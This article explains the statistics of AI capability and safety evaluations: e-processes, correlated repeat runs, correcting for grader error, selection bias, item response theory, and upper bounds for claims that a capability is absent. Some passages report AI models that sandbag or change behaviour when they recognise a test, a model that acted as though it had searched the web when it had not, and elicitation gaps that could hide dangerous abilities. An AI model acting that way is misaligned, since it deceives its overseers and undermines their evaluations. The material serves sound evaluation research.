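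Zhou and colleagues first tested the method on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, using simulated answers that were worse in chemistry. They repeated each audit 100 times. An automated auditor that learned from earlier answers found the weakness more often than auditors that followed a sampling plan fixed in advance. The most powerful version of the test let the auditor update its estimate of the failure rate and divided the stake among many starting points, so that early questions used for searching weakened the evidence less.

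The second test used a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. Human annotators had checked 81 notes in 28 categories, and the system agreed with them 88% of the time overall but 58% in its worst category. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told the categories.

The abstract's figure of "as few as 20 observations" needs care, because in the GPQA experiment the decisions after 15 to 25 questions came from an auditor that already knew where the weakness was. Systems without a failure mode passed at high rates, but auditors that were better at searching needed more questions to pass them. Weak auditors also frequently passed flawed systems. Those results were statistically correct, because each system had passed the audit it was given, but Zhou and colleagues warn that people could mistake them for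 proof of robustness. A claim that a failure mode is absent therefore needs a capable search as well as a valid e-process.

Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, wanted to estimate a new model's average score on a fixed set of questions with as few queries as possible. They used earlier models' answers to predict which questions the new model would get right, then chose informative questions and updated a confidence sequence after each answer. The sequence stays valid even if the predictions are bad, but it narrows more slowly.

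Experiments on synthetic data compared two kinds of bet. One uses the predictions as the alternative hypothesis in a likelihood ratio, and works best when the predictions are good. The other bets on an estimate of the average that stays unbiased even when the predictions are wrong, but it performs badly if some questions have very little chance of selection. No rule for choosing questions was best everywhere, and picking them at random was often competitive, so a safety evaluator with few runs has little reason to prefer an elaborate selection rule. The confidence sequences narrowed more slowly when the new model differed greatly from its predecessors, as a model with a sudden new capability would.

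Sequential tests can also work inside a single agent run. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns a separate verifier's scores for each of an agent's actions into a rule for stopping runs that are likely to fail. On one data set, this kept up to 90% of the agent's accuracy while using 80% of the tokens. The saving would be attractive when a run takes 15 hours, but every run stopped by mistake that would have succeeded would count as a failure and lower the measured success rate. The rule also has to be fitted to earlier runs, and limiting such mistakes to 5% of successful runs with 95% confidence requires at least 59 earlier successes, far more than most agent evaluations produce.

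### Twenty-one criteria for a measure of evidence

Chugg and colleagues collected 21 properties that statisticians from different schools want from a measure of evidence, and checked which measures have them. Eight of the properties are especially relevant to small evaluations.

| Property | P-value | Likelihood ratio, two fixed rates | Maximum likelihood ratio | Bayes factor, analyst's own prior | E-values |
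|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Means the same at every sample size | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Limits false alarms | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Yes |
| Can test a range of rates | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same for every analyst | Partly | Yes | Yes | No | Partly |
| Needs no rival hypothesis | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Can combine dependent results | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Favours the truth as data accumulate | No | Yes | Partly | Yes | Some |
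| Allows optional stopping within an experiment | No | Yes | Only formally | Yes, without error rates | Some |

Two entries are debatable for pass/fail runs. The "yes" for the maximum likelihood ratio in the first row is generous, because the ratio's average grows with the number of runs when the null is true. The "no" for Bayes factors in the second row is correct in general, but not when the null is a single rate, as in example A.

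E-values do worst on properties that depend on how the analyst constructs them. Some can give more evidence against a broad hypothesis than against a narrower one that it contains. This is incoherent, because ruling out the broad hypothesis also rules out the narrow one. If two teams design separate e-values for two batches of runs, the product is valid but may differ from the e-value that one team would have calculated for all the runs together. An e-value can also depend on features of the experiment that did not affect the data, such as a voltmeter's upper limit when no reading came near it. For each of the 21 criteria, Chugg and colleagues found at least one e-value or e-process that meets it at least partly, but they found none that meets them all.

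Ramdas and Grünwald say the criteria don't all matter equally, so their list is not a scorecard. Using it as one would also favor e-values, because they helped to develop e-values, and some of the criteria about continuing or stopping experiments come from the e-value literature or are new in their paper. But those criteria matter most to an evaluator who doesn't know when testing will end.

### What the flexibility costs

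E-processes usually have less power than a fixed-sample test with the same number of runs. In example A, if the true success rate is 20%, the exact test detects that it is above 5% in 32% of evaluations. The uniform-prior e-process reaches 20 within the ten runs in only about 25% of evaluations. Both raise false alarms about 1.1% of the time, so the e-process's lower power doesn't bring fewer false alarms. Its advantage is that the evaluator can continue testing after run ten and the evidence stays valid.

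Brannath and Fischer note that tests based on e-values often leave part of the permitted false-alarm rate unused, and they recommend learning from adaptive designs, which clinical trials have used for decades to change plans partway through. Suppose an evaluator plans the 29-run absence test and the first ten runs are all failures. A model at the 10% threshold would then pass with probability 0.9¹⁹, or 13.5%. The evaluator may replace the remaining 19 runs with any new test that would pass such a model at most 13.5% of the time. Brannath and Fischer prove that adaptive designs and tests based on e-values are formally equivalent. The two differ in emphasis, since adaptive designs are meant to use the whole permitted false-alarm rate, while e-values leave room to continue indefinitely or to choose the significance level later.

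The result also depends on the bet. *Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) points out that a badly chosen e-process can be valid and still have no power. For the absence test with a 10% threshold, the choice of planning alternative changes the result substantially.

| Planning alternative | Each failure multiplies evidence by | Each success multiplies evidence by | Failures in a row to reach 20 | True rate below which evidence tends to grow |
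|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.11 | 0 | 29 | None above zero |
| 1% | 1.10 | 0.1 | 32 | 4.0% |
| 5% | 1.06 | 0.5 | 56 | 7.2% |

A bet on a 1% success rate builds evidence quickly if the model almost never succeeds, but it tends to lose money if the true rate is 5%, half the 10% threshold. An evaluator who can't choose between the alternatives can split the stake evenly over all rates from 0% to 10%, which requires 43 failures in a row. As with any e-value, the evaluator has to choose the bet before the first run.

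A small e-value is not, in general, evidence for the null, because the result depends on the bet. Chugg and colleagues give the extreme case of a bettor who never risks anything and still has exactly $1 after any amount of data. If the e-value compares the null with a specific rival that someone seriously believes, a small value can support the null, but only over that rival. Suppose a model succeeds in 5 of 100 runs. The bet on 1% gives an e-value of 0.09, which favours a rate of 10% over 1% by about 12 to 1. The same results favour a rate of 5% over 10% by about 5 to 1. A developer who reported only the 0.09 would make the model look more dangerous than the runs suggest.

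## How many independent trials a report contains

The formulas for p-values, Bayes factors and e-values assume that the trials are independent, that the grader scored each one correctly and that the evaluator reported them all. If any of these assumptions fails, a result of "3 of 10" may be much weaker evidence than the calculated values indicate, or evidence about a different question.

### Repeats of the same task

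Suppose an evaluator runs a model ten times on each of ten tasks. If the model nearly always solves the easy tasks and nearly always fails the hard ones, later runs on a task mostly repeat the result of the first. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures this repetition as the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between tasks rather than from chance differences between runs of the same task. It ranges from 0, when the model has the same success rate on every task, to 1, when it either always solves or always fails each task.

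A single pass/fail run has a variance, V, which depends on the average success rate. Two runs on the same task have a covariance of ρV, and two runs on different tasks have none. With n runs in total and m runs per task, each run shares its task with m − 1 others, so the variance of the overall average is:

variance = (V/n) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Independent runs would give a variance of V/n. The effective sample size is the number of independent runs that would give the same variance as the correlated ones:

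effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ten tasks, ten runs of each and a ρ of 0.5, the effective sample size is 100/5.5, or about 18. Running each task once would have given 10, so the other 90 runs added the equivalent of only about eight independent trials. Further repeats could add at most two more, because the effective sample size can't exceed the number of tasks divided by ρ.

Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, derive the same variance in a different form and illustrate it with simulated results from 20 tasks, each run 20 times. Treating the 400 runs as independent gives a standard error of 0.025, while accounting for the grouping of runs by task gives 0.073. By that measure, the 400 runs provided about as much information as 47 independent runs.

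Repeated runs of the same agent task are often strongly correlated. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations*, Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues (2025) ran most of their agents 64 times on each question. They found values of ρ between 0.30 and 0.77 on the GAIA agent benchmark and between 0.50 and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests whether a model can find and combine facts from several documents. With GAIA's values, ten tasks run ten times each would give as much information as 13 to 27 independent trials.

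For a fixed number of runs, adding tasks is better than adding repeats. Mustahsan and colleagues calculate that, if task differences contribute five times as much variance as luck does, running 100 tasks four times each gives a standard error 68% lower than running 10 tasks 40 times each. Safety evaluators can't always follow this advice, because building a new simulated network may take far more work than rerunning an old one.

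Repeats are more useful for comparing two models on the same questions, since much of the variation in question difficulty then cancels out. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) found that random variation between a model's answers to the same question usually adds more noise to such comparisons than the choice of questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, two models scoring around 50% must differ by about 11 percentage points for the difference to be significant if the evaluator ignores the pairing. Comparing them question by question and averaging over repeated answers reduces this to between 2 and 4 points.

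### These tasks or tasks like them

The effective sample size above applies when the tasks represent a wider population. If an evaluator cares only about the ten tasks in the test, their difficulties are fixed, and more runs can make the estimate as precise as the budget allows.

This distinction is central to *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* by Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published in February 2026 as NIST AI 800-3. The paper uses "benchmark accuracy" for performance on a fixed set of questions and "generalized accuracy" for performance on all the similar questions that the set might have contained.

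All ten runs in example A were on one simulated corporate network. If the question is whether the model can take over that network, they count as ten trials. If the question is about corporate networks in general, and ρ is 0.5, they count as only 10/5.5, or about 1.8, trials. The value of ρ has to come from somewhere else, because runs on one network can't show how much success rates vary between networks.

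To estimate generalized accuracy, Keller and colleagues recommend a generalized linear mixed model, a statistical model that gives each question its own difficulty. In its simplest form, it is:

log-odds of success = model's ability + question's offset

The offsets follow a normal distribution whose spread the evaluator estimates from the data. The generalized accuracy is the success rate averaged over that distribution. HiBayES uses a Bayesian version of this method.

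Keller and colleagues applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks. NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the work, shows that the method gave estimates of generalized accuracy similar to simple averages, but with narrower intervals. The narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as the shape of the distribution of difficulties, and ten tasks are too few to check that shape or estimate the distribution's spread well.

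The mixed model can also separate variation between questions from variation between attempts at the same question. A group of models averaged about 83% both on word problems about tables and on a test of logical fallacies. According to NIST, results on the table problems varied more from question to question, while results on the fallacies varied more between attempts at the same question. Repeating questions would therefore have added less information about the table problems than about the fallacies.

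Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include uncertainty about which tasks the benchmark happened to contain. *PhysDesignBench* (2026), which tests whether agents can design optical components, ran 26 tasks three times each. With the tasks held fixed, the interval was 0.305 to 0.326. Resampling the tasks made it about eight times as wide, 0.230 to 0.400. Because ρ was 0.93, the 78 runs were equivalent to about 27 independent ones.

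A report with many test items may still contain few independent trials. *Success Rates Are Not Model Properties* (2026), a study of models that control robots, used 10,030 task variants made from only 40 base tasks. Resampling the base tasks instead of the variants made the intervals 1.8 to 3.7 times as wide on average, depending on the group of tasks. It also reduced the number of model pairs for which a correction to the test had clearly changed the gap between the two models, from 111 to 82. A safety benchmark of 1,000 harmful requests would have the same weakness if the requests were rewordings of 40 originals.

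These wider intervals still assume that the tasks are like a random sample from the population of interest. Evaluators usually choose tasks that seem relevant or are practical to build. Milletarì and Kundu point out that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

An average also doesn't show how the successes are spread over the tasks. A model that succeeds in 30% of runs may solve 30% of the tasks every time and never solve the rest, or it may solve each task 30% of the time. With five attempts per task, an attacker would solve 30% of the tasks in the first case but could expect to solve about 83% in the second. In their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers at Princeton recommend running each task several times and reporting the variation for each one. They used five runs per task in their own research.

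### Errors by the grader

A grader may be a program, a person or another AI model. Suppose it wrongly passes 1% of failed runs, and its errors are independent. If a model fails 100 runs, the probability of at least one false success is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Even one false success could lead evaluators to report a capability that the model doesn't have.

If the grader's error rates are known, evaluators can correct for them. Let s be the probability that it passes a real success and f the probability that it passes a failure. The proportion of runs it passes, p, will on average be:

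p = θs + (1 − θ)f

Solving for the success rate gives:

θ = (p − f) / (s − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978. Suppose a grader passes 5 of 100 runs and is known to pass 90% of real successes and 2% of failures. The corrected success rate is (0.05 − 0.02)/(0.90 − 0.02), or 3.4%. This grader understates true success rates above about 17% and overstates lower ones, because most runs are then failures that it could wrongly pass.

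Evaluators have to estimate the grader's error rates from a sample of runs that people have also scored. If people check 100 failures and find that the grader wrongly passed two, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for f is 0.2% to 7%. The corrected success rate in this example would be 5.3% at the lower end of that interval, but at the upper end the formula gives a negative number, which evaluators would report as zero.

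Lee and colleagues include this uncertainty in the variance of the corrected rate. If people check m₀ failures and m₁ successes, it is approximately:

variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

When θ is small, the term for false passes usually matters more than the one for missed successes, so evaluators should have people check more failures than successes. Suppose they check 20 successes in addition to the 100 failures, and the grader passed 18 of those 20 successes. The method of Lee and colleagues, which makes small adjustments to the counts, then gives a 95% interval of 0% to 11% for the success rate.

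*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, as it is for a poor grader. If a grader passes 60% of successes and 40% of failures, s − f is 0.2, and dividing by it multiplies any error in p by five.

Missed successes matter most for claims that a behavior is absent. If a grader never marks a failure as a success but misses a fifth of real successes, an upper bound of 10% on the recorded rate means the true rate could be as high as 12.5%. With only ten runs, having people read every transcript is simpler than applying a correction.

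### Why high agreement is not enough

Many researchers show that an AI grader agrees well with people, then analyse its scores as if they were correct. In the evalstats study, Arawjo simulated this practice and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Even at a kappa of 0.81, tests on pass/fail scores gave false positives about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

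A high kappa doesn't rule out errors that favour one of the groups being compared. If a grader scores long answers too highly, for instance, its scores may match human scores on most items and still average higher for a model that writes more. With enough items, this small bias becomes statistically significant.

Arawjo also found this in real data from 860 student essays on four topics. The average score from six AI graders had a kappa of 0.66 with human scores, which researchers commonly call "substantial agreement". A test on the AI scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.00019), but the scores from trained human raters showed no significant difference (p = 0.47). Correcting the AI scores with 30 human-scored essays per topic raised the p-value to 0.31.

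The correction, prediction-powered inference, starts with the average human score on a random subset. It then adjusts that average based on the difference between the grader's average on all the items and its average on the subset. Arawjo recommends at least 30 human scores per condition, and the package's minimum of 15 items also applies to these scores.

Random subsets are less suitable when successes are rare. If a model succeeds in 3% of runs, a random sample of 30 has a 40% chance of containing no successes, so evaluators may be unable to estimate how often the grader misses them. The correction used by Lee and colleagues lets evaluators collect successes separately, provided the grader misses these as often as it misses successes in the evaluation.

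### Choosing the best of several results

Evaluators often try several prompts, checkpoints or scaffolds (the software that lets a model act as an agent) and report the best result. This is a reasonable way to look for a dangerous capability, since an attacker would also use whatever works best. But the highest score is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates the success rate of the configuration that produced it.

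The table shows the size of the effect when every configuration has the same true success rate and the evaluator runs each one ten times.

| Configurations tried | Average best score if θ is 5% | Average best score if θ is 20% | Chance that the best score is at least 3 of 10 if θ is 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 20% | 1.2% |
| 5 | 13% | 35% | 5.6% |
| 10 | 17% | 41% | 11% |
| 20 | 21% | 45% | 21% |

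A model with a 20% success rate will appear, on average, to have a rate of about 41% in the best of ten configurations. In example A, the p-value of 0.0115 would be incorrect if the three successes came from the best of ten configurations.

The configuration with the highest score may not be the best one. Arawjo wrote eight prompts for a small model that sorted customer support requests and tested them on 120 requests. In repeated random samples of 20 requests, the prompt with the highest score was an inferior one 43% of the time.

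The remedy is to choose the configuration on one set of tasks and measure its success rate on another. In the table's example with a 20% success rate, fresh runs of the winner would average 20%, however high its first score was. Fresh runs on the same tasks remove the luck in the original runs, but a prompt may also suit the tasks used to develop it, which evaluators can detect only with new tasks. Similarly, Arawjo warns against adjusting an AI grader's prompt on the human-scored items that will later be used to correct the grader, because its errors will then look rarer than they are.

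Splitting a small evaluation leaves few tasks for the test. An evaluator with ten tasks might use five to choose a prompt and have only five left. If that is too few, the report can give the results of every configuration instead.

Selection can also make a model look safer. Suppose a developer runs five checkpoints ten times each, and all of them have a true success rate of 20%. There is a 43% chance that at least one checkpoint will have no successes. A developer who reported only that checkpoint would seem to have evidence that the capability is absent.

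If a model behaves deceptively in one run in a thousand, someone who searches 5,000 runs will almost certainly find an example. A report that publishes the transcript should also state how many runs the evaluators searched and how many contained the behaviour.

### What item response theory adds

Some test questions also provide more information than others. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human tests, estimates how difficult each question is and how well it separates strong test-takers from weak ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) applied it to 192 models and eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 questions in total.

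Their statistical model gives the probability that an AI model passes a question as:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a × (ability − difficulty)))

Here P is the model's probability of passing a question, and a is the question's discrimination, which determines how quickly P rises with ability. The information a question provides about ability is a² × P × (1 − P), which is greatest when P is 50%. For the same discrimination, a question the model has a 50% chance of passing provides about 25 times as much information as one it has a 99% chance of passing.

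An adaptive test chooses each question to suit the current estimate of the model's ability. On three of eight benchmarks, about ten adaptive questions estimated the full score with 18% to 34% less error than ten random ones. With 50 questions, random selection was as good or better on five of the eight.

Evaluators can't put the results of an adaptive test into the binomial formula. The test selects questions that the model has about an even chance of passing, so the proportion passed is a poor estimate of its success rate on the whole benchmark. Evaluators have to convert the results into an estimate of that rate using the questions' estimated difficulties.

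The analysis also shows that the eight benchmarks provide fewer than eight independent pieces of evidence. Three factors, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance in the models' abilities. Ability on HarmBench and ability on SORRY-Bench, which both test whether models refuse harmful requests, had a correlation of 0.89. Both were negatively correlated with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful. An average over all eight would count refusal several times and partly hide the drawback of refusing too much.

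Item response theory can also help detect models that behave differently because they recognise a test. A model that fails easy questions and passes hard ones has an unusual pattern of results, even if its total score is ordinary. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. With the false-alarm rate set at 10%, a check for unusual patterns caught 90% of cases in which the models were extra cautious only in their weakest category of harm, and 97% of cases in which a trigger phrase set off the caution. It caught only 35% of cases in which they were extra cautious throughout, but comparing their ability with earlier estimates caught 84% of those. The models were following instructions, and a model trained to evade such checks might be harder to catch.

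Evaluators can use these methods only after many other models have answered the same questions. Even with many models, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues got unstable estimates at first. When they fitted the statistical model separately to two halves of the group, the 25 AdvBench questions that discriminated best in one half kept only 28% of their discrimination in the other. Adding priors raised this to 68%. Ten new agent tasks tried on three or four models provide far too little data for these methods, and difficulties estimated from older models may not apply to a model with a sudden new capability.

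## Claiming that a dangerous capability is absent

No number of failures can show that a model's success rate is zero, so evaluators who claim that a capability is absent have to state a success rate that their results rule out. Ruling out even a moderately low rate takes more trials than most agent evaluations have.

### The upper bound after no successes

A model with a success rate of θ fails n independent runs in a row with probability (1 − θ)ⁿ. The upper bound is the highest θ at which this probability is still 5%. Setting (1 − θ)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for θ gives:

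upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

In example B, with no successes in ten runs, the bound is 1 − 0.741, or about 26%. A model that succeeds a quarter of the time would fail ten runs in a row about 6% of the time, so the result doesn't rule out that success rate, let alone one at the 10% threshold. The Clopper-Pearson interval for the same data went up to 31% because it allows a 2.5% error at each end. A claim of absence needs only the upper end, so it can use the whole 5% there.

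For larger n, the bound is close to 3/n. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and the logarithm of 1 − θ is close to −θ when θ is small, so nθ is about 3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand (1983). The rule gives 30% for ten runs, which is a little too high, and 1% for 300 runs, which is almost exact.

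| Upper bound wanted | Runs needed with no successes | Runs needed with one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 |

Many public benchmarks of harmful requests are large enough for the 1% row but not for the 0.1% row. AdvBench has 520 requests, and a model that answers none of them harmfully has an upper bound of 0.57% on its rate of harmful answers. But Kaur calculates that a model with a true rate of 0.1% would still get a clean result 59% of the time, so "no harmful outputs in 520 prompts" does not show that the rate is zero.

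All these figures assume independent runs, and overlap between runs always makes a result with no successes more likely. Suppose the success rate varies from task to task around an average of 10%, with an intraclass correlation of 0.5, and the evaluator runs one task ten times. If the rates follow a beta distribution, a common choice for proportions, the chance of ten failures is 74%, compared with 35% for independent runs.

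### Absence as a one-sided test

Medical researchers face a similar problem when they want to show that a new, cheaper drug is not much worse than the standard one. In a non-inferiority trial, they decide beforehand how much worse would be unacceptable, and their null hypothesis is that the new drug is at least that much worse. A small trial will then usually fail to support the drug, because it has too little data to reject the null.

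In a test for absence, the null hypothesis is that the success rate is at or above the threshold, and the evaluator may claim absence only after rejecting it. Equivalently, the upper confidence bound on the success rate must lie below the threshold. A developer who instead takes "no capability" as the null, and reports that the results don't contradict it, benefits from running fewer trials because a smaller test is less likely to detect the capability.

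In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, a workshop paper at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi framed absence claims as one-sided tests and derived exact tests and power curves for them. They applied the tests to published data and found that several widely cited evaluations with negative findings were underpowered at the thresholds implied by their policy claims, though the abstract doesn't name the evaluations. The finding is plausible, since even zero successes in ten runs can't support an absence claim for any threshold below 26%.

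An absence test also needs enough trials to clear models whose true success rate is below the threshold. The table gives the probability that each of two tests clears a model against a 10% threshold. Both tests wrongly clear a model at the threshold slightly less than 5% of the time.

| True success rate | 29 runs, no successes allowed | 61 runs, up to two successes allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 75% | 98% |
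| 2% | 56% | 88% |
| 5% | 23% | 41% |

A model has at least an 80% chance of passing a test that allows no successes only if its true success rate is about a thirteenth of the threshold or lower. An evaluator who expects occasional lucky successes should therefore plan from the start for a larger test that allows at least one success.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report that when a capability is truly absent, a sequential test based on Wald's needs up to 40% fewer trials on average than tests that allow for some successes. Any test, sequential or not, needs at least 29 runs to show that a model's success rate is below 10% with at most a 5% chance of error, because a model that succeeds 10% of the time fails 28 runs in a row 5.2% of the time.

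### Choosing the threshold rate

The right threshold depends on how many attempts an attacker can make. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 100 attempts is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. An evaluator can also calculate the threshold per attempt from the overall chance of success that a decision-maker will tolerate. The table shows the results for a tolerance of 5%.

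| Attempts available to the attacker | Highest acceptable rate per attempt | Failures needed, with no successes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 59 |
| 10 | 0.51% | 585 |
| 100 | 0.051% | 5,841 |

This holds only for independent attempts. Retrying the same network adds nothing if the model always fails on it.

The evidence has to be stronger when a mistake would do more harm. Kaur sets the required strength by comparing the loss from deploying an unsafe model with the loss from an unnecessary delay. If the first loss is 100 times the second and the prior odds are even, the results have to favour the safe hypothesis by at least 100 to 1. Kaur's safe hypothesis is a harm rate half as high as the unsafe one. Telling 0.5% from 1% by that margin takes 915 clean trials, and telling 0.005% from 0.01% takes about 92,000. If the safe hypothesis were a rate of zero, 459 clean trials would be enough to rule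 out 1% by the same margin, so an evaluation report has to state both rates.

Developers seldom express their thresholds as rates, and without a rate, outsiders can't check whether an evaluation had enough trials. Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, for example, describes what a model would enable a team to do. According to *Section 2*, a summary of part of the Claude Mythos Preview system card, the policy Anthropic adopted in February 2026 puts less weight on yes-or-no thresholds and more on overall risk assessments. *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* argues that developers usually don't explain why their results, which often look strong, indicate safety.

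A developer may prefer a high threshold because it makes the model easier to clear and the test cheaper to run. A regulator or an independent evaluator is therefore better placed to set it, using threat experts' estimates of how many attempts an attacker could make. If the developer sets the threshold, it should at least publish its reasoning before testing starts.

### Several capabilities at once

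Suppose a developer tests a model for five dangerous capabilities, each at the 5% level, and publishes a list of those it concludes are absent. If the model is exactly at the threshold for all five and the tests are independent, the chance that the list wrongly includes at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests, so each of the five must reach the 1% level. With a 10% threshold, that raises the number of clean runs needed per capability from 29 to 44. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a less strict correction based on the Simes test. It sorts the five p-values from lowest to highest and compares the lowest with 1%, the next with 2%, and so on up to 5%. If any p-value is at or below its limit, the evaluator can reject the hypothesis that all five capabilities are present. This shows only that at least one is absent, which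 is of limited use in a safety report. To conclude that particular capabilities are absent, the evaluator needs a further procedure built on the same idea.

A developer may want to make the single claim that all five capabilities are absent. This needs no correction for multiple testing if the developer makes the claim only when the model passes every test. If the claim is false, the model has at least one of the capabilities and would have to pass the test for it, which happens at most 5% of the time. Adding more tests can only make a false claim less likely.

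Requiring a model to pass all five tests lowers power. A model with a true success rate of 1% for every capability passes each 29-run test 75% of the time, but passes all five only 23% of the time. With the 61-run tests that allow two successes, it passes all five 89% of the time. A developer whose model fails one test may be tempted to publish only the four it passed. Those results would be separate claims, so each test should have met the stricter level.

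In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI applied a correction of this kind to a preregistered claim that GPT-5.4 showed no new type of misaligned behaviour in ChatGPT traffic at or above a certain rate. Williams and colleagues audited about 700,000 sampled items from the period after release and found no new type. They assumed that there were at most ten new types, and that the audit would find any type that appeared at least ten times. The Bonferroni correction divides a total error probability of 5% by ten, which leaves 0.5% for each type. At a rate of 0.00286%, a type would appear about 20 times on average and fewer than ten times with a probability of 0.5%, so this was the lowest rate they could rule out.

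The rule of three would have given a bound of about 0.0004% for the same sample, almost seven times lower. The higher figure is more credible because it allows for several types and doesn't require the audit to notice a behaviour that appears only once. It still depends on the audit never missing a type with ten or more examples. The only direct support for this was a retrospective analysis in which the audit detected "calculator hacking", a fairly common behaviour in which the model used a browser tool as a calculator while acting as though it had searched the web. The 0.00286% threshold also came from the sample size, so it reflects what the audit could detect, not what rate would be tolerable.

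### Why more failures can't make up for weak elicitation

An upper bound applies only to the tested elicitation, and a thousand more failures with the same prompts and tools wouldn't change that.

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, conclude that evaluations can't establish upper bounds on capability. They argue that nobody has a principled way to tell whether elicitation is the best possible, and that further training, better scaffolding or new ways of using a model may later let it succeed at tasks it had failed. Their main example is GPT-4 Turbo, which exploited 5% of the buffer overflow vulnerabilities in a cybersecurity benchmark. With new scaffolding from a project called Naptime, the same model exploited 71% in a single attempt and all of them in several attempts. A model that can perform parts of a dangerous task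 might also learn the missing parts from material in its prompt.

A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let a be the probability that the evaluator's elicitation would work if the model had the capability. If it works, the model succeeds at rate θ, and if it doesn't, the model always fails. Then:

P(no successes, given that the capability is present) = (1 − a) + a × (1 − θ)ⁿ

Suppose the elicitation has an 80% chance of working (a = 0.8), a model with the capability would then succeed in 10% of runs (θ = 0.1), and a model without it never succeeds. Ten failures then favour absence by 2.1 to 1, and 29 failures by 4.2 to 1. However many runs fail, the ratio cannot exceed 1/(1 − a), which here is 5 to 1. To reach 20 to 1, an evaluator must be at least 95% sure that the elicitation would have worked. Beyond a few dozen runs, better elicitation is likely to be a better use of money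 than more runs.

Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*, reach a similar conclusion about whole sets of tests. In their mathematical model, an AI system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test detects. Tests for levels beyond the system's ability never detect anything, so the estimate can be too low but never too high. If the tests detect danger at a constant rate k per unit of severity, the estimate falls short of the true level by about 1/k on average. If evaluators have no tests above a certain level, the estimate cannot exceed that level, so the shortfall grows as the system's abilities increase beyond it.

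Barnett and Thiergart's conclusion is right about a model's full potential, but a decision about misuse doesn't always depend on that potential. They accept that, for misuse by people, evaluators need to find only the abilities that attackers could find, but they think current evaluations don't meet even this standard. They consider the problem worse for AI systems that act autonomously, because a misaligned system might use abilities that no human evaluator had brought out.

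### Stronger elicitation, margins and checks for underperformance

Evaluators can have advantages that attackers lack, such as versions of the model without safety training and permission to fine-tune it for the dangerous task. If they still fail at the task, an attacker with fewer resources probably would too. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, this argument no longer holds if someone steals or publishes the model's weights, and it is weaker against states, which may put more skill and money into the task than the evaluators did.

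The evaluator can measure the quality of the elicitation with a positive control, a model already known to have the capability. In Kaur's illustrative case, a red-teaming campaign succeeds against 90% of models with the capability and 10% of acceptable ones, so one failed campaign favours absence by 9 to 1. If the campaign also succeeded against 85% of acceptable models, its failure would favour absence by only 1.5 to 1, so a high success rate against capable models isn't enough. The whole campaign counts as one trial, even if an expert tries 100 prompts, each based on the last answer.

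Positive controls need enough trials too. If the procedure exposes the capability in 9 of 10 attempts on the control, the true proportion could be as low as 61% at 95% confidence. The capability may also be easier to elicit from the control than from the model under test, especially if the evaluators trained the control to have it.

Evaluators can also check whether performance still rises as the model gets more time, tokens or attempts. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* asks for results with a larger budget on an RNA design task. Anthropic gave the model one million tokens, worth about $50, and gave human participants two to three hours of skilled work. The reviewers estimate that the humans had 2 to 10 times the model's resources, but they agreed that the model probably did not cross Anthropic's threshold. The claim that a capability is absent is more convincing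 if the score has levelled off, though a new kind of scaffolding could still raise the score.

Evaluators can allow for imperfect elicitation with a safety margin, by requiring a lower measured rate. If better methods might multiply the success rate by five, an evaluator with a 10% threshold could require an upper bound of 2%, which takes 149 clean runs. The improvement from Naptime was a factor of 14, and a margin that large would require an upper bound of about 0.7% and more than 400 clean runs. No safety margin is large enough if the true rate is zero with the old tools and substantial with the new ones.

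Developers can also build the margin into the task by testing for easier "precursor" capabilities and acting when those appear. Early versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks included such a margin. Barnett and Thiergart object that the gap between the precursor and the dangerous capability may be smaller than expected, or both may appear at once. Margins can also shrink with each release. Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5 did not cross its threshold for novel weapons, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models".

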